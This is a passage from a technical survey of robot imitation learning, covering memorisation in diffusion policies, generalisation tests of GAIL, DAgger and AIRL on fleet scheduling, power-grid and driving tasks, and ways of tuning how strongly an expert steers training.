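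Yeganegi and colleagues' results count against that stronger claim. Their method, PAC-DP, replaces each fixed network weight with a probability distribution and penalises distributions that move far from their starting point, which limits how closely the network can fit the demonstrations. They report higher success rates than for ordinary diffusion policies, with the largest gains when demonstrations were few. If memorisation were the main reason for success with little data, one would expect the penalty to hurt most in those cases.

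Simple lookup also fails on harder tasks. Mishra and Manchester compared a policy that repeats the nearest stored action with one that uses their exact solution plus some smoothing, which blends the actions of similar recordings. Neither needs any training. The last column gives published success rates for diffusion policies with two network designs, and all the policies received object positions instead of images:

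| Task | Nearest stored action | Smoothed exact solution | Trained diffusion policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.96 and 1.00 |
| Square | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.93 and 0.89 |
| Transport | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.82 and 0.84 |
| ToolHang | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.87 |

Trained policies therefore do more than repeat the action from the nearest raw state. They could still be looking up actions with a better, learned measure of similarity, as ALT does. The comparison can't rule this out because the nearest-action policy had no learned encoder. Blending alone recovered much of the difference on Square and Transport.

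Mishra and Manchester found that their policy copies a recording where recordings are sparse and blends them where several are similar, and they say that trained diffusion policies behave the same way. Copying in sparse regions can trap a robot in a loop. If the nearest recording is still the same one after the robot finishes a sequence, the robot repeats the movement indefinitely. Both kinds of policy got stuck in such loops when pushing a T-shaped block from one corner of the workspace.

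Network design and pretraining affect whether a policy memorises, as does the amount of data. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the 2026 conference paper, compares three policies trained on the same demonstrations. The diffusion policy memorised them. ACT, which predicts action sequences with a transformer, interpolated between them but performed poorly in unfamiliar conditions. GR00T, a large pretrained vision-language-action model, interpolated and was also robust. A policy trained on thirty demonstrations therefore does not necessarily memorise them, and pretraining may compensate for some of what the demonstrations lack.

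### More data and longer training

He and colleagues expect diffusion policies to generalise once they have enough data, and an experiment on an artificial task confirms that they can. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave every action 16 numbers. Only the first determined whether the action was valid. Because the other 15 were random, a policy could match a stored action in all 16 numbers only by copying it.

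With 1,000 recorded actions, the policies mostly produced near-copies of them, whereas the expert's new actions almost never came that close to a recorded one. With 100,000, copying fell almost to zero, and the policies reproduced the expert's full range of valid choices. The task is much simpler than controlling a robot, so these numbers do not indicate how many demonstrations a real arm would need.

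Training time has a similar effect. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same simulated threading task. On held-out observations, the two policies' predictions first became more alike and then drifted apart again, as each fitted its own recordings. Sun and colleagues also measured how close each policy's actions were to its training set, compared with new expert actions:

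R = (average distance from the policy's actions to the nearest training action) / (average distance from held-out expert actions to the nearest training action)

A value below 1 means that the policy stays closer to the recordings than the expert does. R fell as training continued.

Longer training can raise a policy's average success rate while making it fail from some starting positions. For example, if the success rate rises from 50% to 90% at one position and falls from 30% to 0% at another, the average rises from 40% to 45%. Sun and colleagues found this kind of shift in simulation. They detected it by running each policy several times from each starting position and counting the positions with at least one success.

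On a real robot pushing a T-shaped block, a policy trained on 680 demonstrations did better at epoch 46 than at epoch 200, the end of training. The margin was 10% on single attempts and 20% when one success in five attempts was enough. The earlier version was selected by the spread of its action errors on held-out demonstrations, so the choice required no robot trials.

They also reduced overfitting by training a second generative model to produce new pairs of observations and actions, which made up half of the policy's training data. In simulation, this preserved success from the harder starts without lowering the average. Chew Chia and colleagues instead record several expert actions for exactly the same observation. With little data, the policy still memorises, but it memorises several possible actions instead of one. Their method requires an expert that can supply actions repeatedly from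 the same state, which is easiest in simulation or with a planning program.

### Do the policies need to store distributions at all?

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2026) offer a different account of why generative robot policies work. In their tests on standard cloning benchmarks, a two-step regression policy essentially matched policies built on flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. They conclude that learning the full distribution of expert actions matters less than researchers had believed. This weakens the case that diffusion itself explains the good results, but it does not refute the lookup account, since a regression network can also memorise.

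Some diffusion models also do not replay their training data exactly. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a diffusion planner that generates whole paths through a maze. It learned to solve the maze, but its paths tended to be longer than those in the training data. A planner that recalled complete paths at random would have kept the same range of lengths. Nishi and colleagues attribute the difference to small local deviations, such as swapping a piece of one path for a similar piece of another.

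### Measuring recall in GAIL and DAgger agents

The same measurement could show whether the Labyrinth agents failed in new mazes by replaying old routes. A researcher would record each agent's path in a held-out maze and calculate its distance from the training routes. Many training mazes share a route, so the two nearest routes may be identical, in which case calculating S would require dividing by zero. To avoid this, the researcher could remove duplicates or use R instead. If the expert's routes in new mazes were on average two tiles from the nearest training route and the agent's were 0.2 tiles away, R would be 0.1, which would be strong evidence of replay.

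For GAIL, the comparison should include the agent's own practice runs as well as the demonstrations, because the agent may have memorised a route it discovered itself. A high score in the original environment would be weak evidence that the agent can generalise, because GAIL trains it to match the expert there.

DAgger's later labels do not form complete expert sequences, but its expert can label new states. A researcher could therefore test the agent on a held-out state where the expert's action differs from the one stored for the most similar training state. Choosing the stored action would indicate recall.

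A score that compares positions could miss the forward arc that MAGICAL's agents repeated from different starting points, whereas one that compares actions would detect it. Researchers should report success alongside either score, because a replayed movement may still complete the task.

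## Applications with new scenarios: fleet scheduling, power grids and highway driving

Researchers have also tried these methods on practical problems, including fleet scheduling, power-grid restoration and driving. They did not measure how much the methods recalled from the demonstrations, so the scores mean little unless we know how much the test scenarios differed from those demonstrations. GAIL did well on new days of fleet scheduling, but those days closely resembled the demonstrated ones. It did badly in grid restoration and driving, at least partly because it had learned the original task poorly.

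### Scheduling a fleet of air taxis

Poddar, Paul and Chowdhury (2024), in *A Graph-based Adversarial Imitation Learning Framework for Reliable & Realtime Fleet Scheduling*, simulated a city where 40 electric aircraft carry passengers between eight landing sites, called vertiports. Whenever an aircraft is ready, a central scheduler sends it to another vertiport or has it wait 15 minutes. The aim is to maximise daily profit.

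Poddar and colleagues used a genetic algorithm as the expert to produce demonstrations for 100 simulated days. This search program repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best schedules in a pool of candidates. It planned 60 decisions, ran them in the simulator and then planned the next 60. It took about 13 minutes to schedule a day, compared with two seconds for the trained policy.

The policy receives the vertiports as one graph and the aircraft as another. Each vertiport's entry includes its position, the number of parked aircraft and the time a charger will be free. Each aircraft's entry includes its destination and battery level. A graph neural network combines the information from linked entries, and other parts of the network process demand, fares and costs. The policy then outputs a probability for each destination.

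Training began with 1.5 million steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward for profit at the end of each episode. GAIL then continued from the resulting policy for another 400,000 steps. These are the average daily profits:

| Scheduler | 100 demonstrated days | 100 new days |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (the expert) | $17,603 | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning, then GAIL | $17,587 | $17,813 |
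| Reinforcement learning alone | $15,727 | $15,902 |

GAIL earned more on the new days, but those days were probably a little more profitable, so the increase doesn't mean that it scheduled better. The policy trained by reinforcement learning alone, which was trained on neither set, also earned more on the new days, by $175. GAIL's lead over that policy was $1,860 on the demonstrated days and $1,911 on the new ones, so there is no sign of a generalisation gap. Without the expert's result on the new days, we don't know whether GAIL still matched the expert there.

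The policy does not seem to have memorised the expert's schedules either. It earned more than the expert on 55 of the 100 demonstrated days, and the daily differences were large in both directions. Replaying the schedules would have kept its profit close to the expert's each day. It may have learned a simpler habit of keeping aircraft flying, which is useful on almost any day. The scheduler told aircraft to wait about 72 times a day with reinforcement learning alone, and about 52 times after GAIL.

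The new days differed from the demonstrated ones only in the simulator's random numbers. These set the passenger requests, take-off delays, number of aircraft that start at each vertiport, route closures and breakdowns (Paul, Witter and Chowdhury, 2024, *Graph Learning-based Fleet Scheduling for Urban Air Mobility under Operational Constraints*). Each of the 28 routes has at most a 5% chance of closing, so on average at most 1.4 close per day. Each aircraft has at most a 0.5% chance of breaking down, and fewer than one day in five has a breakdown. The vertiports never moved, so this test is more like a new start in a familiar maze than a new maze.

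### Restoring a power grid

In *ARM-IRL* (Sahu, Venkataramanan and Macwan, 2025), agents had to restore a simulated power grid after an attack or a fault. In one problem, the agent redirected data around a router that an attacker had overloaded. In another, one to three power lines failed, and the agent opened and closed switches until all critical customers had power again. A third problem combined the two. Hand-written rules served as the expert for the data network, and a graph-search method served as the expert for the switches. In the rerouting problem, DAgger's corrections came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning with PPO.

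Sahu and colleagues measured how many steps each agent took to reach the goal, so a faster agent is better:

| Method | Rerouting data | Switching power lines | Combined problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | Over 40% fewer steps than an untrained policy (six-router network) | Slower than the expert | Slower than DAgger |
| DAgger | Faster than BC and PPO | Faster than the expert | Faster than BC and PPO |
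| GAIL | Faster than BC and DAgger, after 300,000 steps of practice | No better than PPO | Much worse than on the separate problems |
| AIRL | Faster than GAIL, after 30,000 steps | Reduced the number of steps | Faster than the expert, after 150,000 transitions |

Sahu and colleagues report results for two data networks, one with six routers and one with eight, but no test of an agent on a network it was not trained on. A policy could not move between the two unchanged, because the agent redirects one router at a time on the six-router network and three at once on the other. Within a network, each episode has a randomly chosen attack, set of loads or line failure. The attacker always targets one of the same three routers, so an agent soon trains on attacks against all three. Sahu and colleagues write that AIRL is more robust than GAIL to changes in the environment, but their experiments do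 not test this.

GAIL's collapse on the combined problem is therefore a failure to learn the training task. Sahu and colleagues point to GAIL's need for a lot of practice, and note that experts designed for the separate problems may be poor guides to the combined one. Poor demonstrations alone probably do not explain the collapse, since AIRL did well with the same kind of expert.

The form of the reward may also have contributed, although the study did not test this. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so GAIL's reward, which is always positive, encourages delay, while AIRL's, which is often negative, encourages finishing early. Because the study counts steps, this difference would favour AIRL whatever the two agents had learned about the grid. It might also help explain why AIRL finished faster than the expert it imitated.

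### A grid with a different line missing

De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, did test policies on grid configurations left out of training, but they used only a form of behavioural cloning. The policies relieve overloaded lines by changing how equipment is connected inside substations. They were trained on a small grid with all 20 lines working and on versions of it with one of six lines switched off, then tested on versions with one of two other lines switched off. Switching off a line is similar to moving one wall in a maze, because power that used to flow through that line has to take another route.

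They compared an ordinary network, which receives the whole grid as one long list of numbers, with two graph networks. One graph linked only the equipment that was currently connected. The other also linked equipment that an action could connect. On familiar configurations, the network with the richer graph did best, then the ordinary network, then the one with the simpler graph. On the held-out configurations, both graph networks generalised better than the ordinary one. Tests on familiar configurations alone would not have shown this advantage of the simpler graph.

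*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) also tested cloned policies under conditions absent from their training data, here unplanned outages. It suggests that covariate shift may have worsened the results and recommends DAgger. DAgger could help if the simulator switched lines off during training and the expert labelled the resulting states. Those outages would then be part of the training data, so a test of generalisation would need different ones.

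### Predicting what drivers do

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 47 people playing a driving game. Each player drove on a three-lane road with 35 other cars and, every 0.2 seconds, could change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. An episode ended when the player crashed, ran out of fuel or cleared the road by overtaking every other car.

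All participants drove in the same 22 traffic scenarios. The researchers held out four and trained a separate model of each person on the rest. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's action in the held-out scenarios. It also shows how far the model's rates of crashing and clearing the road were from the person's when the model drove, as an average in percentage points:

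| Model | Actions matched | Difference in crash rate | Difference in clearing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 79.4% | 25.7 | 14.1 |
| Standard AIRL | 62.9% | 16.3 | 12.3 |
| GAIL | 61.1% | 27.0 | 14.6 |

Cloning's 79.4% accuracy is no better than always predicting "do nothing", because people did nothing in 79.4% of the held-out steps. The cloned models' probabilities may still contain more information than their top choices, but accuracy measures only the top choices.

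The driving results are worse. People crashed in 72.9% of the held-out episodes and cleared the road in 14.6%. A model that crashed every time would differ from them by 27.1 points in crashes and 14.6 in clearing, and GAIL's differences were almost exactly these. Cloning was not much better. AIRL drove more like the participants, even though it matched far fewer of their individual actions. The crash penalty that Kim and colleagues added to AIRL's learned reward helped it do so.

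A companion task, in which 52 people guided a pedestrian across busy roads, helps to separate poor learning from memorisation. Here the researchers held out eight of 40 shared maps. The percentages of actions matched, from one training run per participant, were:

| Model | Training | Held-out maps |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 76.5 | 68.8 |
| Standard AIRL | 57.0 | 54.4 |
| GAIL | 57.2 | 46.1 |

AIRL lost only 2.6 points on new maps, but it failed to match 43% of the training actions, so its main problem was a poor fit. GAIL fitted the training data equally poorly and lost 11 points on new maps, which is more consistent with some memorisation. Its discriminator was much larger than AIRL's in this task, with 256 units per layer instead of 8, so the difference may not come from the algorithm. Cloning lost more accuracy than AIRL between training and new maps but was still the most accurate on new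 maps.

AIRL may fit people poorly because it assumes that they plan far ahead. Kim and colleagues therefore trained four policies with different limits on how far ahead they count rewards. In one highway run, standard AIRL matched 62.4% of actions and the policy with the shortest limit matched 65.1%. An equal mixture of all four policies matched 68.8%, and a mixture whose weights depended on the situation matched 72.0%. Limited foresight explains only part of this improvement, because mixing several policies can help on its own and the situation-dependent weights were fitted directly to people's recorded actions, much as in cloning.

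The held-out highway scenarios were close to the training ones, with the same road, rules and number of cars. The researchers chose the four scenarios to cover a representative range of difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, warns that learned rewards may not transfer to different road shapes or traffic densities, which would be larger changes than any in this experiment.

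### How far away is a new scenario?

"Unseen" describes quite different tests in these studies:

| Study | New in the test | Same as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet scheduling | Demand, delays, closures, starting positions | Vertiports, number of aircraft |
| Grid restoration | New random draws of attacks, loads and line failures | Network, possible targets |
| Grid with a missing line | Which line is switched off | The rest of the grid |
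| Highway driving | Arrangement of traffic | Road, rules, number of cars |

Testing how well old actions work in a new scenario is more useful than listing how the scenario differs. A scenario can look very different and still require the same actions, while one missing power line can change the right action everywhere. In fleet scheduling, for example, a researcher could find the demonstrated day most similar to each new day and replay the expert's schedule from it, skipping any flights that had become impossible. If this earned nearly as much as the GAIL policy, the new days would be too similar to the demonstrated ones to test generalisation. None of these studies reports such a check.

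A low score in new scenarios also needs to be compared with the score achievable there. De Jong and colleagues estimated this by training an additional model on data from the held-out grid configurations. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of training scenarios and 40% of new ones, and a second agent trained directly on the new scenarios succeeds in 45% of them. Then only five points of the first agent's 20-point drop come from failing to generalise, and the other 15 arise because the new scenarios are harder for this kind of agent. If the expert succeeds in 95% of the training scenarios, the first agent's 35-point shortfall in those scenarios is a failure to learn the original task.

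### Why did fleet scheduling go well?

The most plausible reason is that the scheduler was pretrained. Before GAIL training began, it already earned 89% of the expert's profit on the demonstrated days, so it had largely avoided the optimisation problems seen in grid restoration. However, Poddar and colleagues do not report a GAIL run from scratch, or one that continued reinforcement learning for the same extra 400,000 steps without demonstrations. Some of the $1,860 improvement could therefore come from longer training. The discriminator may also have helped by scoring every decision, whereas the profit reward came only at the end.

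The demonstrations covered 100 different days, with roughly 240 decisions in each. That variety probably helped, but it can't be enough on its own, because the Labyrinth agents learned from 100 different mazes and still failed in nearly all the new 5×5 ones. Drawing the test scenarios from the same source as the training scenarios wasn't enough either, since the Labyrinth, grid-restoration and highway tests also did this.

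The main evidence for the graph representation is de Jong and colleagues' test on a power grid with a missing line. In fleet scheduling, the graph may have made the task easier to learn, but the policy was not tested on a changed network. Moving one vertiport would test this. Adding a ninth would be harder, because another part of the policy uses a table of routes whose size depends on the number of vertiports.

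Daily profit is also not very sensitive to occasional mistakes. If 5% of the scheduler's decisions earned nothing and the rest were unaffected, it would lose about 5% of its profit. In Labyrinth, by contrast, one wrong move could keep the agent from reaching the goal.

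## Setting how strongly the expert steers training

The fleet scheduler trained without expert data for its first 1.5 million steps, before GAIL introduced the expert's schedules. Engineers can control the expert's influence more finely by letting the expert take some of the learner's moves, starting practice in places the expert visited, or mixing the expert's data with the learner's own. Each setting changes how many expert labels and environment steps training needs, and how much computation. The reductions can be large, but none of these settings gives the learner a new layout to learn from.

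### DAgger's mixing parameter

In DAgger, β is the probability that the expert, and not the learner, chooses the agent's move at a given step of a training rollout. Ross and colleagues write the policy that acts in round i as

πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ

where π* is the expert and π̂ᵢ is the current learner. They typically set β to 1 in the first round, which makes that round an ordinary demonstration. After that, β can drop straight to 0 or shrink by a constant factor each round. If it halves over five rollouts of 100 steps, the averages are:

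| Round | β | Steps where the expert acts | Steps where the learner acts | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 6.25 | 93.75 | 100 |
| Total | | 193.75 | 306.25 | 500 |

The expert labels all 500 states, whether the expert or the learner chose the actions that led to them. So β changes which states the expert labels but not how many. If β dropped to 0 after the first round, the expert would act in only 100 steps but would still supply 500 labels. The computation per round doesn't depend on β either. DAgger refits the policy to all the data after each round, so one pass per round covers 100 + 200 + 300 + 400 + 500 = 1,500 examples, three times as many as a single pass over the final dataset.

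A high β keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach. It also hides the consequences of the learner's mistakes, because the expert soon corrects them. Suppose the learner reaches the end of a dead end only if it makes ten moves without the expert taking over. The chance of that is 0.1% when β is 0.5 and 52% when β is 0.0625.

The theory requires the average β over all rounds to approach 0. Ross and colleagues prove that the states visited with the expert's help differ from those the learner reaches alone by at most 2Tβ. The largest possible difference is 2, so the bound is informative only when β is below 1/T. For T = 100, β falls below this threshold in round 8 under the halving schedule, but not until round 45 if it is multiplied by 0.9 each round.

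The kart experiment used only one schedule, with the expert driving in the first round and the learner in all later ones, so it doesn't show which β works best. In Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues compared that schedule with nine others, which multiplied β by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 each round. Every run had 20 rounds of 5,000 labelled steps. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, Mario travelled 3,030 units on average with a factor of 0.5, the best of the nine, and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. With a factor of 0.9, learning was much slower, and performance was still improving in round 20, when the expert made about 14% of the moves.

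Ross and colleagues suggest that a little help from the expert made the data more varied. Without it, the early rounds contained many nearly identical records of Mario stuck against an obstacle. The evidence is thin, because the difference is less than 2% and the halving schedule was the best of nine attempts. The result does show that β can stay high for too long, and that the simplest schedule was almost as good as the best.

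### Asking for fewer labels

*Physical AI* describes three other variants of DAgger that use human intervention to reduce the number of labels. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help only in unfamiliar states, where several trained policies disagree, or in risky ones, where its estimated chance of finishing the task is low. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to intervene and takes over when the policy performs poorly. Sirius weights each recorded step in training based on the history of takeovers.

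Whether such corrections are good value depends on their price. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, assume that a label in a state the learner reached costs C times as much as one recorded step of a demonstration. Their method, STAGGER, asks for one label per rollout and updates the policy immediately. With N such labels, its shortfall from the expert is at most about

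u × T × log B / N

where u is the cost of recovering from one wrong action, as in DAgger's bound, and B is the number of policies in the learner's family. The same budget buys C × N recorded steps for cloning, which guarantee a shortfall of at most about

R × T × log B / (C × N)

where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode. STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. If an episode is worth up to 1,000 points and any mistake costs at most 10 to repair, a correction can cost many times as much as a recorded step and still be worth buying. If mistakes are irreparable, u is close to R and the advantage disappears.

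Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated control tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps. On several, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, although it gained less on the easier tasks, such as Ant and Hopper. The experts were neural networks, so Li and Zhang assumed C in their analysis instead of measuring it from human work.

STAGGER uses fewer labels than DAgger but more environment steps and policy updates. If each rollout stops at a randomly chosen step, each label takes about 500 environment steps on average, plus a policy update, whereas DAgger gets a label from every step. This tradeoff is good when a person supplies the labels and the environment is a fast simulator, but poor when the expert is a program and the learner is a physical robot.

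Li and Zhang also combine recorded demonstrations with later corrections. At C = 3, five demonstrations of 1,000 steps and 500 corrections would total 5,000 + 1,500 = 6,500 units. The combined method first rules out every policy that disagrees with a demonstration, then uses corrections to choose among the rest. It did better than either source of data alone in some tasks and at some values of C.

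### Starting where the expert has been

GAIL needs no further labels, but it can need a lot of practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) shows how much in the worst case. Suppose every sequence of moves leads to a different place and only one place has a reward. With four possible moves and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ sequences, about a trillion, and the learner may have to try a large share of them. The number of interactions can grow as |A|ᵀ, where |A| is the number of possible moves and T is the number of steps.

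The demonstrations already show where the good states are, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner there. In the 20-step example, the learner can start one step before the reward and try four moves. It then starts two steps before the reward and again compares only four moves, because it has already learned what to do next. Working backwards takes 20 × 4 = 80 trials if every move always has the same effect. For the general case, they prove that the practice needed in each round of training grows only in proportion to T³|A|², apart from factors for accuracy and the size of the networks' families.

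GAIL's success on ordinary control tasks shows that these tasks are much easier than this worst case, so an exponential speed-up in theory does not predict one in practice.

However, errors can compound again. The learner has practised mainly from the expert's states, but in a real run it starts at the entrance and its own mistakes affect where it goes next. Swamy and colleagues prove that an average training error of ε can lead to a loss of up to T²ε, and that some environments produce a loss of this order. The classical bound for cloning grows at the same rate.

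Their method still has an advantage over cloning, because it learns through practice what its later choices will do. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor with three lanes and loses a point for every step in the bottom lane. The expert always stays in the middle. The learner does too, except that at step 2 it has a 5% chance of moving down, and if it does, it never comes back. Cloning copies the expert's first move, straight ahead, and loses about five points on average over 100 steps. With practice, the learner finds that it should move up first, so that a later slip only returns it to the middle lane.

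To limit compounding errors, Swamy and colleagues' FILTER method mixes the two kinds of start. Each rollout begins in an expert state with probability α and from an ordinary start otherwise. The loss is then at most the smaller of T²ε and Tε′, where ε′ is the error measured from ordinary starts. They could not prove that mixing makes both errors small, because good average performance across the two kinds of start does not guarantee good performance from either.

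FILTER learned faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of the five environments tested. For simulated walking and running, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1, perhaps because the robot had to learn to get up to speed before it could copy the expert's gait. Gradually lowering α was no better than keeping it at 0.5. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, α = 1 worked best.

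The method needs a simulator that can place the agent in any chosen state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. It also assumes that the learner can use the expert's states. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) examines cases where the learner cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour. For example, if the expert jumps a gap that the learner can't cross, practising on the far side doesn't help. The paper gives a condition under which starting from the expert's states still avoids quadratic errors, and it also studies starting from other states.

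### Mixing the expert's data with the learner's

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) presents two methods that give a similar benefit without moving the agent to chosen states in the real environment. HyPE trains the policy on a mixture of the learner's and the expert's steps, both rewarded by the current discriminator, so the learner has examples of good behaviour before it finds any itself. HyPER also learns a model of the environment and starts the learner from expert states inside that model, where any state is available.

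On simulated walking and running tasks, HyPE and HyPER approached the expert's performance with less practice than the alternatives, including FILTER. HyPE ran for a million environment steps and HyPER for only 150,000. HyPER also has to train its model and practise inside it, and this extra computation offsets some of the benefit of the reduction in environment steps.

AntMaze was harder, and all the existing methods that practise in the environment, including FILTER, scored zero. HyPE made some progress but did worse than cloning unless it used expert starts. Without expert starts, HyPER did better than cloning, and it matched cloning's score in about a tenth of the environment steps that HyPE needed with expert starts.

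FILTER did well in AntMaze in the earlier paper, but Ren and colleagues explain that its strongest results there also used mixed data, which that paper did not mention explicitly. Those results are therefore weaker evidence for expert starts alone than they first appeared.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) isolates the effect of mixing more directly by training the same algorithm with and without expert samples in its stored data. The agents trained with expert samples learned much faster, reaching 90% of the expert's score on four tasks in 140 to 299 rounds of 5,000 steps, or about 0.7 to 1.5 million steps.

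Żołna and colleagues found with their fixed reward rule that a policy trained on mixed data can improve even if the discriminator is useless. Good imitation by such a method is therefore weak evidence that its reward would be useful in a new environment.

### Adding a cloning loss to GAIL

Another option is to add cloning to the policy's objective:

policy loss = λ × (cloning loss on the demonstrations) + (1 − λ) × (GAIL's policy loss)

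The weight λ sets the mix of cloning and GAIL, with pure cloning at λ = 1 and pure GAIL at λ = 0. In *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020) combine the two because cloning learns within a few iterations but stops short of the best performance, while GAIL needs few demonstrations but many environment steps. They report stable training with fewer environment steps in control tasks, grid worlds and image-based tasks. The cloning loss needs no new labels and adds little computation, but someone has to choose λ.

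The weight can also be too high. Ren and colleagues warn that pulling a policy towards a cloned one can make it average different ways of doing a task. If half the demonstrations steer left around a tree and half steer right, a policy that minimises the squared error steers straight into the tree. Swamy and colleagues add that the cloned policy can introduce compounding errors into a task where GAIL would have none. In Ren and colleagues' walking and running tasks, HyPE and HyPER learned faster than a GAIL-like method with a cloning loss.

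Engineers can also change how many policy updates they make for each discriminator update, as Sestini and colleagues did, but this doesn't give the policy any additional expert data.

### Experts who see more than the learner

Stronger expert influence can make a policy worse if the expert acts on information the learner lacks. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four doors. The first needs a fixed code and is worth 1 point. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and two are worth −2 points each, and their positions change every episode. The expert knows which door is worth 2 points and opens it. The learner cannot tell, so imitation teaches it to choose among the three at random, for an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67 points. Without the hidden information, the best policy is to enter the code and collect 1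 point.

More labels don't help, because the expert never demonstrates the code. Weihs and colleagues prove that ideal imitation averages the expert's choices over all situations that look the same to the learner. Following imitation with reinforcement learning also fails if the code is long, because the learner first has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

Their method, ADVISOR, sets the weight on imitation separately for each state:

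loss = w(s) × (imitation loss) + (1 − w(s)) × (reinforcement learning loss)

The weight w depends on an auxiliary policy that is trained only to imitate the expert and has the same information as the learner. If this policy can predict the expert's action, the learner can imitate that action too, so w is high. Otherwise, w is low and the learner relies on the environment's reward. Specifically, w = exp(−kd), where d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's choice and the auxiliary policy's prediction, and k controls how quickly the weight falls as d grows.

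If the expert always chooses one action, the formula simplifies to w = qᵏ, where q is the probability that the auxiliary policy gives to that action. With k = 4, the weight on imitation is 0.012 in front of the three doors, where q is 1/3, and 0.81 in a corridor where q is 0.95.

ADVISOR scored the full 1 point on the door problem, compared with 0 for reinforcement learning alone and −0.59 for pure imitation. Weihs and colleagues also tested it in realistic 3D buildings, where the agent had to reach a given point or find a type of object. These are the success rates on validation episodes, in percent, after 10% and 100% of training:

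| Training | Reach a point, 10% | Reach a point, 100% | Find an object, 10% | Find an object, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 54.7 | 79.0 | 11.1 | 31.6 |
| Imitation | 35.5 | 76.7 | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| Fixed mixture of both | 56.7 | 78.2 | 11.7 | 19.8 |
| ADVISOR | 67.3 | 88.2 | 22.7 | 29.9 |

ADVISOR learned much faster than reinforcement learning alone in both tasks, but ended up slightly worse at finding objects. In that task, the expert mainly reduced how much practice the agent needed.

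Full training took 50 million steps for reaching a point and 100 million for finding an object, and a single model could take a week on one graphics processor. The main version of ADVISOR also uses the expert's action at every step of practice, which is practical when the expert is a path-finding program but unrealistic with a person. Unlike the imitation methods, ADVISOR also needs a reward from the environment.

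An alternative is to change the expert. In a grid world, Weihs and colleagues found that learners performed almost optimally when the expert's field of view matched theirs, and much worse when the expert could see even slightly further. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) trains the better-informed expert together with the learner, so that the expert does not adopt behaviour the learner cannot copy. *To Distill or Decide?* found that training an expert with random noise added to its movements can make it easier to copy.

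Extra information often helps, though. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) cites driving research in which imitating an agent with perfect perception worked much better than learning from raw sensors alone. According to *To Distill or Decide?*, copying such an expert takes less computation than reinforcement learning without the hidden information, but which method produces the better policy depends on how random the hidden dynamics are.

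### What expert queries can add

Asking for corrections does not always help, even when the expert sees no more than the learner. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied problems with a finite number of states, |S|. Cloning from N demonstrations has an expected loss of at most order |S|T²/N, and they prove that in the worst case no method can improve on that order by querying the expert during N episodes of its own. This is because some states remain unvisited however the learner uses those episodes, and it has to guess how to act in them.

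If the learner knows the effects of actions, its worst-case loss with a deterministic expert falls to the smaller of T√(|S|/N) and |S|T^1.5/N, ignoring constants. With 100 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is 10 with known dynamics and 100 for cloning, which is the most the learner could lose. This is a theoretical reason for the kind of practice GAIL uses, although GAIL has to learn about the dynamics by trial and error. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that when demonstrations are scarce, the practice required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving that error takes about four times as much practice.

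Foster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about queries for policies that use the same parameters at every step. Their proof uses an example with two states and two actions. Mistakes in it are easy to correct, yet no interactive method improves on cloning's dependence on T and the number of episodes. This result is compatible with Li and Zhang's because Foster and colleagues count whole episodes, whereas Li and Zhang count labelled states. A learner that chooses which states to ask about can use fewer labels even if it cannot reduce the number of episodes.

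Foster and colleagues also describe cases where interaction does help. In one, the expert's first move follows a complicated random rule, but correcting a wrong first move is simple. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can guess the first move and learn only the correction. In another, the expert's choice in a state it never visits would reveal which of two policies it follows. A learner that deliberately goes to that state can identify the expert's policy almost at once, but DAgger gains nothing because it doesn't search for such states.

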